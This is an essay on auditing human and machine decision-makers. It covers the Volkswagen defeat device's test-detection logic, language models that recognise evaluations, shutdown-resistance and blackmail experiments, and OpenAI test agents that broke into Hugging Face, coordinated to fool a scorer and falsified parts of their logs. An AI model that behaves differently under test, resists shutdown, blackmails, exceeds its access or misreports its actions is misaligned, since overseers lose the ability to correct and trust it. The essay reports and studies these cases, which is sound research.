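People can be mistaken about their own reasons. In experiments on "choice blindness", psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A recruiter who sincerely says she rejected Lakisha for lack of experience could be wrong in a similar way, so an audit is better evidence than her explanation.

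In 2022, researchers tested whether people also overestimate how well they understand *other* people's decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box*, asked about 400 online participants how well they understood the way a recruiter, or an algorithm, evaluates applicants from video interviews. Some participants gave their rating straight away, and others first had to explain the process in detail. Two similar experiments concerned a judge who estimates whether a defendant will reoffend and a radiologist who examines scans. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

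| Decision-maker | Rating before explaining | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Hiring algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Risk algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Diagnostic algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People felt they understood the human much better until they had to explain how the human did it. Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because we imagine how we would make the decision ourselves and assume other people do it the same way. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very hard. When participants tried to explain how the judge did it, those told it was easy lost 1.38 points of confidence in their understanding, compared with 0.48 for the others. For the algorithm, the difference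 between the two groups was too small to be meaningful. Asking people in another experiment to think about how they differed from a radiologist also reduced the illusion of understanding.

These results support Zerilli and colleagues' suspicion about why people worry less about human decisions. But participants rated their own understanding, and nobody measured how well they could predict a decision, so the results don't show that recruiters and algorithms are equally opaque. In the hiring experiment, participants still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm after trying to explain the decisions, so the illusion may account for only part of the difference.

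Recruiters and software may not be equally opaque, because giving a reason can change what a person does next. Some philosophers call this *mindshaping*. A recruiter who tells a colleague that she rejected someone for lack of experience has committed herself to treating other applicants the same way, and the colleague can complain if she doesn't. Even if her reason was false when she gave it, it may become a better guide to her later decisions. Similarly, in follow-up studies of choice blindness, people who had defended the face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the pair again.

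Many programs that explain an algorithm's decisions have no such effect. They try different inputs, build a simple approximation of what the algorithm does, and report the features that seem to matter most. If the explanation names experience but the algorithm relies on postcodes, the algorithm will keep relying on postcodes. People who are used to human reasons may trust the explanation more than they should.

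This is a good argument against treating the two kinds of explanation as equivalent, but its strength depends on the recruiter keeping her word, which an auditor can check by sending her more applications. The contrast also doesn't hold for every machine. A language model that writes down its reason and rereads it before judging the next applicant may be influenced by it, and an auditor could test that the same way.

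It seems right to require more transparency from software than from a recruiter in two situations. The first is when a technical fault caused the decision. Suppose a program deletes everything after an accented letter, so José's employment history disappears before it reaches the model. "He lacks experience" would accurately describe why the model rejected him, but nobody could fix the fault without examining the program. The second is when one system makes decisions for many employers. An applicant whom one recruiter rejects unfairly can try another company, but if fifty companies use the same program, they may all reject her for the same unfair reason.

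The same standard should therefore apply to the decision, whether a recruiter or a program makes it. Neither should reject someone who would have got an interview under a name that suggested another race. A company can't excuse its software by pointing out that its recruiters were worse, although that may be a good reason to prefer the software while fixing it. Recruiters shouldn't escape an audit just because they can give plausible reasons for their decisions.

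We can hold recruiters and software to the same standard without requiring the same evidence from both. It is reasonable to ask a company to test its software on 24,000 pairs of applications, because the test is cheap and the company controls the program, but it would be absurd to ask a recruiter to read 48,000 résumés. If a recruiter rejects Lakisha, she may never learn whether another name would have got her the interview. An employer whose program rejects her can run her application again that afternoon under other names, provided it has kept the application, the instructions and the version of the model it used.

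## The Volkswagen defeat device: a controller that recognised the test

When an employer tests hiring software with made-up applications, the result is useful only if the software treats real applications the same way. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that ran the emissions controls in full during official emissions tests but cut them back on the road. There, the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases linked to asthma and other lung disease. American law calls such software a *defeat device*.

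The test was easy to recognise because regulators publish it. The car stands on a *dynamometer*, which lets its wheels turn while it stays in place, and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American pattern lasts about 31 minutes and covers about 18 kilometres. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that a public pattern lets independent testers repeat the test fairly, but also lets manufacturers know exactly when their cars have to be clean.

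### Three cars in California

Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and in the hills (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Two of the cars also went through the official test in a California laboratory. The report didn't name the cars, but a presentation by the researchers' centre, CAFEE (2019), did. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

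| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | No laboratory test | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it in the hills |

On the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx as it had in the laboratory. Several innocent explanations looked weak. The researchers found no fault codes in any of the three cars. They had also started the road tests with warm engines, which usually produce less NOx than cold ones. The Jetta's emissions rose while it was burning soot out of its filter, but they less than doubled, so this couldn't explain the increase. And the BMW stayed within the limit on most of these routes, so it was possible for a diesel car to do so.

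But the BMW also went far over the limit in the hills, so a high reading on the road wasn't proof of cheating. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. They had done a black-box assessment with a changed input, the road instead of the dynamometer, and established that two cars behaved very differently on the road, but not why.

An older case shows how hard it is to tell a careless repair from a plan to cheat when such a difference in emissions is the only evidence. In the early 1990s, General Motors built Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This dealt with a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Testers kept the air conditioning off, so they never saw the increase. According to Contag and colleagues, the company had to pay 11 million dollars and recall the cars.

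### An employee explains

California's regulators and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain the results. According to a statement of facts that the company later agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, employees falsely blamed causes including driving patterns and technical problems. The regulators then threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed his superiors and told the California regulators that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. A supervisor admitted to the defeat device two weeks later.

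The EPA made the matter public on 18 September, announcing that about 482,000 cars emitted up to 40 times the limit (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

### What the code did

Contag and colleagues later worked out how the software recognised a test. They studied the engine controllers' code, along with technical documents that car enthusiasts had passed around online. A typical version worked like this:

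1. When the engine started, the software checked that the temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits. If so, it assumed that a test might be under way.
2. It then tracked how long the car had been driving and how far it had gone.
3. It compared the distance with upper and lower limits for each moment of up to ten driving profiles, several of which closely matched official tests.
4. Once the car had strayed outside every profile, the software switched to road mode.

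Some versions also checked whether the steering wheel had turned by more than 20 degrees, since nobody needs to steer on a dynamometer. The code called the result of these checks the "acoustic condition", so even someone reading the code could have missed its purpose.

The early software stayed in test mode, which kept emissions low, when the signals were ambiguous, because a car that wrongly switched to road mode during a test would have failed. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. They changed the software to start in road mode and switch when it detected a test, and they activated the steering check to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen told customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

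Contag and colleagues also wrote a program to search for this kind of device automatically. It found a possible defeat device in 406 of more than 900 versions of the software, and took less than two minutes per version on average. But it looked for profiles of time and distance, so it wasn't designed to find a timer-based device that they had discovered by hand in a Fiat.

Once somebody suspects that a car recognises the test, outside testing can go further than it did in 2014. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for detecting suspicious changes in emissions control using only vehicle tests. For instance, an investigator could keep the car on the dynamometer and have the driver gradually depart from the official driving pattern. If emissions jumped and stayed high after the driver returned to the pattern, hills and weather couldn't be the reason. This would be good evidence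 that the software was responding to the test, but it wouldn't show who had intended that.

That evidence came from documents and testimony. According to the statement of facts, an engineer warned in a May 2006 email that the function was "pure" cheating and that the company absolutely could not use it in that form in the United States. That November, employees explained the device to the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that illustrated how the software worked, and in 2015 employees destroyed many more.

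The code doesn't clearly show even who made the device. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the controllers, had created it and that Volkswagen had switched it on. The statement of facts attributes the design to Volkswagen's employees and an engineering company that Volkswagen half owned, and traces the idea to Audi. Both accounts could be right if one firm wrote the code at another's request, but somebody would have to find the request to establish that.

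### The hundredth input

The Fiat's timer worked because emissions tests are short. A controller can keep emissions low for as long as a test normally lasts and then let them rise. A longer test would catch it, but a controller set to wait longer would pass that test too.

The mathematician Edward F. Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), a paper on what someone can learn about a machine by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs. McCarthy's *Models of Epistemological Systems* (1977), a short proposal for describing a robot's beliefs and purposes from outside, cites Moore's paper as the first related work McCarthy knew of.

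Moore's machines, like McCarthy and Hayes's automata, have a finite number of internal states. An engine controller, A, that always runs clean needs only one state. Controller B counts its inputs, runs clean for the first 99, and cuts the emissions controls at the hundredth, so it needs 100 states to keep count. An investigator who gives each controller 99 inputs will get identical results. If she continues to 1,000 inputs, she will expose B, but not a controller that waits for the 1,001st.

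Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that gives the same results in that experiment but behaves differently in some other one. So unless we know a limit on the number of states the machine can have, no finite experiment can rule out a machine that will behave differently later.

We can conclude more from a test if we know the maximum number of states a controller can have. Suppose it has at most *n* states and always receives the same input. Within *n* steps it must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself. So if it runs clean for *n* steps in a row, it will run clean for as long as that input continues.

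*n* is usually far too large. A counter with 40 binary digits of memory can delay a change in behaviour for more than a trillion inputs. Testing also gets harder when the input can vary. Suppose a controller misbehaves only after one particular sequence of 20 left and right turns. It needs 21 states to track its progress through the sequence, but there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences to try. A hidden counter or a secret sequence takes up almost no memory, so we can't rule it out for being too big to fit in a real machine, as we could with Block's lookup table for long conversations.

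Moore's result applies as much to a lift that has worked 10,000 times, and in a sense to an honest friend, as it does to a machine built to cheat. We trust the lift because we have no reason to think anyone built it to fail on its next trip. Volkswagen's supervisors had a reason to build a car that changed its behaviour, because they had realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that would meet the new limits and still attract enough American buyers. How far we can trust a clean test result depends partly on what the maker stood to gain by faking one, and an investigator can find that out without opening the machine.

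### Language models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the test detector, but a language model may learn from its training to recognise tests without anyone having planned it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

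Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's model o3 to follow rules against deceiving people, and found that its rate of "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

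The researchers couldn't rule out that part of this large improvement came from the model recognising the tests. Its written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and they found evidence that this belief itself made covert actions rarer. Someone who saw only the model's actions would have had no reason to doubt the 0.4% figure.

The problem has persisted in newer models. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often in Apollo's preliminary trials that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 hiring audit also usually identified it as a fairness test, so their equal treatment of Black and White names is weaker evidence of how they would treat real applicants.

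Counting how often a model mentions a test is a rough measure, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention one without this affecting its decision. Unlike the engineer's 2006 email, a model's remark that it may be in a test is not evidence that anyone intended it to behave differently in tests.

### How much access does an auditor need?

Stephen Casper and colleagues concluded in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs will probably miss rare failures, because there are far too many inputs to try. With access to the weights, she can calculate which inputs are likely to cause failures, study the model's internal activity, or retrain the model slightly to see whether it has abilities it didn't show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have access to documents,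 training data and the results of the company's own tests, which they call "outside-the-box" access.

The Volkswagen case supports them on both counts, since investigators needed the code to learn how the device worked and the company's records to learn who had approved it. It also shows that insufficient evidence can be useful, because without the drives in California the regulators might not have known what to ask.

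Some auditors have gained more access since 2024. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and gave it background information about the model. That year, Anthropic's researchers went further with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found patterns of internal activity connected with recognising artificial situations, suppressed them, and saw the model misbehave somewhat more often in some tests. This is like disconnecting the steering sensor to see whether the car still runs clean. But these researchers were testing their own company's model, and METR could read GPT-5's reasoning only because OpenAI agreed, which a company with something to hide would have good reason not to do.

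### The people behind the software

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, use the Volkswagen case to separate agency from responsibility. In their account, managers wanted cars that would pass the test and perform well, engineers designed a way to achieve this, and the software made it work. The fraud needed all three, but the software contributed only as a cause. The managers and engineers also had intentions, so only they could be responsible.

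Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The AI invents a defeat device, but they still wouldn't hold the AI responsible. They would ask what the managers were thinking when they delegated the task, and whether the people who built the AI had considered that it might find an illegal solution.

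They argue partly that computation and intention are different kinds of thing, although they admit they can't prove that a computer could never have intentions. Their other reason, which doesn't depend on this, is that they see responsibility as a way of getting people to behave better, so it belongs with those who can prevent the harm. That's a good reason to keep looking for the humans involved, but finding that a human decision started the chain of events doesn't show that the decision was bad. If the managers had taken every sensible precaution against an illegal solution, it would be hard to call them negligent.

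The more immediate worry in the real case is that judging the software from the outside could have shifted blame away from the people responsible for it. Suppose an investigator had judged the engine software by the same questions she would ask about a person. It could have kept emissions low on the road, since it did so in the laboratory. Nothing outside it forced it to pollute, and it changed its behaviour when the circumstances changed. She might have concluded that the software was the culprit and made Volkswagen replace it, while the supervisors who approved it kept their jobs. The case had no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the engineers knew what the software would do, but treating the software as the wrongdoer could have made it look as if there were one.

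Defenders of the outside method can answer that judging the machine was never meant to replace judging its makers. As with Judson and colleagues' self-driving cars, a finding that an engine behaves as if it were built to cheat is evidence against its makers and a reason to ask for their emails. This answer works as long as somebody asks. Regulators who accept a repair and close the case have not finished their job, because they have judged only the machine.

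Prosecutors in the Volkswagen case also examined the conduct of the people behind the device. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. It had agreed to pay 2.8 billion dollars in criminal penalties and 1.5 billion in civil ones. But the statement of facts mostly concerns supervisors below the Management Board, so it doesn't settle what the board knew.

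German courts have taken much longer. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud, according to Daily Sabah's *Four ex-VW managers convicted of fraud in 'Dieselgate' scandal* (2025). It sentenced two to prison, one for four and a half years, and gave the other two suspended sentences. Cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports that all four see themselves as scapegoats and have appealed. Martin Winterkorn, who ran the company when the scandal broke, denies criminal responsibility, and the court has provisionally closed his case because he is too ill to stand trial.

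A fifth fraud trial opened in Braunschweig more than eleven years after the discovery, cash.ch's *VW-Dieselaffäre* reports. Prosecutors accuse seven former managers and employees of knowing about the device and failing to stop the company from making and selling the cars. The court has scheduled more than 150 days of hearings, up to December 2028, to decide what they knew and what they could have done about it.

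## AI agents that broke the rules: finding out why

Investigators learned from emails and confessions why Volkswagen's software behaved differently during the test. An *AI agent*, a language model that can run commands and send messages by itself, may break a rule without being asked to, in which case there may be no such email. Investigators then have to work out the reason from what the agent did, what it wrote at the time, and what it does when they change its situation.

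### Told to stop before finishing

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, gave language models some simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown so that it could continue, sometimes even after it had been instructed to allow a shutdown.

The user had asked o3 for two things that couldn't both happen, and hadn't made clear which mattered more. A model whose only goal was to finish its maths would also have resisted shutdown, so the resistance doesn't show that o3 was trying to survive.

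In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind changed the instructions to see which explanation was right, starting with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their version, they told the model to collect several problems and then submit all the answers. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. They ran each condition 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if its very next step was to make that request.

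| What the instructions said | When the shutdown came | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | Before it could submit | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and you must allow it | Before it could submit | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | Before it could submit | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | Before it could submit | 100% |
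| The original instructions | After it had submitted | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

The strict count behind the 7% figure treats saving work or submitting early as a failure, as well as sabotage, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93% of runs. A sensible employee might do either if her computer was about to switch off. The rise from 84% to 100% is not purely an effect of priorities, because the clearer instructions also told the model to keep asking for problems. It had sometimes stopped altogether, apparently taking this to be the way to accept a shutdown.

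The last two conditions are better tests of motive. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted harder when it faced deletion, and should still have resisted after its work was done, but the model did neither. The threat of deletion is the weaker test, because a very clear order might override a mild wish to survive. The stronger test came after the model had submitted its answers, when it had no unfinished task to protect, and it complied with the shutdown.

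The experiment could have missed a rare tendency to resist. If a model resisted in 0.3% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that more runs, or a modified set-up, might bring resistance back. They claim only that this experiment is poor evidence of a survival drive, because the results depend so much on how the instructions are worded.

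Gemini may also have been confused about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Its written reasoning raised this possibility in a third of the runs in which it failed to comply under the original instructions. When the instructions mentioned a possible shutdown, there were far fewer failures, but the same possibility came up in 89% of them. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player may reasonably assume that the puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.

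### Palisade's results and a remaining disagreement

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. Its firmest version told models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their set-up and found that it worked less well than their own.

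In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Clearer and stronger instructions again made a difference, and so did their placement. Models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow a shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Confusion about priorities doesn't obviously explain this difference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

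The two teams largely agree about motive. One of the Palisade researchers has since written that he and Nanda both attribute the resistance mostly to something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than a general wish to survive.

A commenter on the original post did not find this reassuring. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if you are still running, so a model can have a reason to resist being switched off without valuing its own existence. One of the researchers replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, the user can add a rule that allowing itself to be switched off takes priority. Such a rule may not work if the model has its own goal that persists across situations. The commenter expected models to keep rediscovering that survival is useful, whatever goal each user gave them. To settle this, researchers would have to test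 whether one general instruction prevents many kinds of unwanted behaviour, including kinds it doesn't mention.

### Blackmail without a conflicting goal

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tried removing the conflict between goals. It gave models control of the email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that Kyle, an executive, is about to replace it with another system and is having an affair. The model can threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the replacement.

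The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the model faced replacement. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. The researchers then removed the assigned goal and said the new system would have the same priorities as the old one. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Another commenter cited this result against Rajamanoharan and Nanda.

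So these models didn't need a conflicting goal to blackmail someone, but the result falls far short of showing that they wanted to survive. In their written reasoning, some argued that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it. Some doubted that the new system had the same priorities, or distrusted Kyle because of his affair, and others just asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the cause was a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

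Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious test. But although the researchers had chosen the model's goal, they didn't choose what it believed. In some runs the model may have happened to be more cautious, which made it more likely both to question the story and to leave Kyle alone. Since models can often recognise a test, a better experiment would vary how realistic the emails were and keep the threat the same.

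The study doesn't show how common such behaviour is elsewhere. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no case in real use. In the same passage, Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", which is too strong a claim given its own doubts about their motives.

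### Washoe and the water bird

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that psychologists made a similar mistake with apes. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But nobody had worked out how often an ape would produce an apt combination by chance.

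Herb Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. He recorded their sessions, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had sixteen signs and mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". Nim might just have learned that he would eventually get the orange if he kept signing.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think that research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that people don't want, has relied too much on striking stories. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to him that it was blind. People who tell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

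They make a similar complaint about the blackmail scenario. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the story closed off other ways of achieving the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They compare a model in such a story to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance is little evidence of what he would do offstage. The comparison is less reassuring for an agent with access to real email, since a threat can do the same harm whether or not the agent is playing a part.

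Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to say in advance what would count as scheming, report how often it happens, and compare it with a control condition that could support a more ordinary explanation. For the shutdown experiments, they suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it follows those instructions inconsistently too, its inconsistency about shutdown may have nothing to do with survival. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's final condition is a more direct control, because it keeps the shutdown but removes the contradiction. It would also be useful to run a version of the blackmail study in which the model could take its objection to someone other than Kyle.

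Summerfield and colleagues accept that a single case can reveal a danger, but argue that it can't show whether the behaviour reflects a lasting tendency. One wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player is cheating, but a pattern of wrong calls that all favour her might.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had written a scenario to tempt them into it. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that specific weakness to get a secret string of text that proves it broke in. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way, so many of the agents had impossible tasks.

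OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

Some of the evidence comes from what the agents did. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how to produce the secret string for any task, so they had little need to steal it. By 10 July most of their messages were about ways to fool the scorer. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, so that others could learn from the results. One went ahead after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath". Its choice is hard to explain by a wish to survive or to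 get a good score for itself.

The agents' beliefs help explain why they didn't just submit the string. They had read a paper about the test and wrote that the scorer would check how they had obtained the string. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the string.

METR also had an AI model search the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found these reasons, and most agents had more than one:

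| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared tools or passwords | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The model classified the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or earlier records as the main reason for about 30. METR warns that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might have looked for an earlier record because it showed how the scorer worked. METR also says it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The fact that the agents could already produce the answers therefore supports METR's conclusion better than the difference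 between 60 and 30 does.

The records were so long that METR's three investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of those agents ran on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators. In about 7% of the records, an agent had falsified part of the account of its own actions, although every case METR found was a small and obvious trial. METR says these problems make it less confident than it would be about a simpler incident.

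### Can we believe what the agents wrote?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it acts, but these steps may not show everything that influenced its decision. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slipped models a hint about the answer to a question. The models often switched to that answer, but their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20 to 30% of cases. Comparing answers with and without the hint revealed its effect, which anyone who read only the reasoning would usually have missed.

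Training can make the problem worse, because a model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. METR says that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning, so this is less likely here. The agents also seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. Some wrote quite openly there about inventing evidence for the scorer, and they had little reason to make up a motive that discredited them.

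It is reasonable to give more weight to an agent's written motive than to the absence of one, especially when its actions support that motive. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to hiding from automatic checks, and OpenAI's researchers had the same impression. That is weak evidence that the agents had no such aim, because the hint experiment shows how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affects its behaviour.

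Written reasoning can also suggest which experiment to do next. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read in Gemini's reasoning that it was worried about its unfinished maths, so they changed the instructions about the maths and watched what happened. The experiment could have proved the reasoning wrong, so they didn't have to trust it.

METR couldn't do the same with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, an internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access to it. OpenAI's agreement with METR also didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. METR thinks a full inquiry should cover both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

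With access to the model, an investigator could give it the same impossible task and tell it truthfully that the scorer checks only the string. If METR is right about the motive, the agent should submit the string without attacking Hugging Face. If it attacks anyway, the scorer was at most part of the reason. The investigator could also look inside the model for activity connected with cheating or being watched, as Anthropic did for test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This might reveal a motive that the agent hadn't written down, but she would still need to change that activity to show that it affected the agent's behavior.

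OpenAI looked for causes in the models' training and found that it had inadvertently taught them to cheat and to communicate with each other, according to *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (Huckins, 2026). The models had learned to delegate work to other agents, and may have carried this habit over to the message board. OpenAI also reported that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some took greater risks as they put more effort into reasoning (quoted in Reece, 2026). Training in teamwork could have led the 21 agents to write about helping others, so their words are weaker evidence of altruism.

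### Who should answer for it?

Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If a person had written that, we would blame him more than someone who hadn't realised he was doing wrong.

The agents sometimes acted on such reasons too. One decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying that it would manipulate a real person, although this agent was probably involved in the hacking. One refusal for the right reason is enough for the reactivity that Fischer and Ravizza require, but an agent that objects to an email and not to a break-in hardly shows an understandable pattern of recognising reasons.

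A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong forum discussion of METR's report, asked for the name of the agent that refused, so that people could honour it. But that agent probably ran on the same model as most of those that joined in. If so, what it happened to have read beforehand may explain its refusal better than its character does. We can't tell from the agents' own words whether they understood what was wrong with the attack, and because of their training, Hakli and Mäkelä's doubt about whether their goals were their own applies to them. These findings aren't enough to justify blaming the agents.

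They are much more useful for repair. If a model resists a shutdown because its instructions conflict, its developer can make the priorities clear. If agents attack outsiders because they won't give up on impossible tasks, the developer can remove those tasks and train the agents to report that they are stuck. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and the agent didn't try to in any of them. Some agents wrote that there was nobody to tell, so a way to reach a person might have helped. If OpenAI had assumed the agents wanted the answers, it might have concentrated on hiding the answers better, which would have done little about the motive METR describes.

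OpenAI's own responsibility depends mostly on other facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. According to METR's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and on 26 June one gained full control of an internal system. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, investigated and moved to a fresh copy of the system. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

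Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. It matters more whether the company should have expected such an attack and what it did to prevent one. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". But we can still ask what the people who delegated the task were thinking, as in Johnson and Verdicchio's imaginary Volkswagen case. METR's investigators used AI to help them read the reasoning of more than a thousand agents, but their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the company's safeguards were adequate or how well it had responded.
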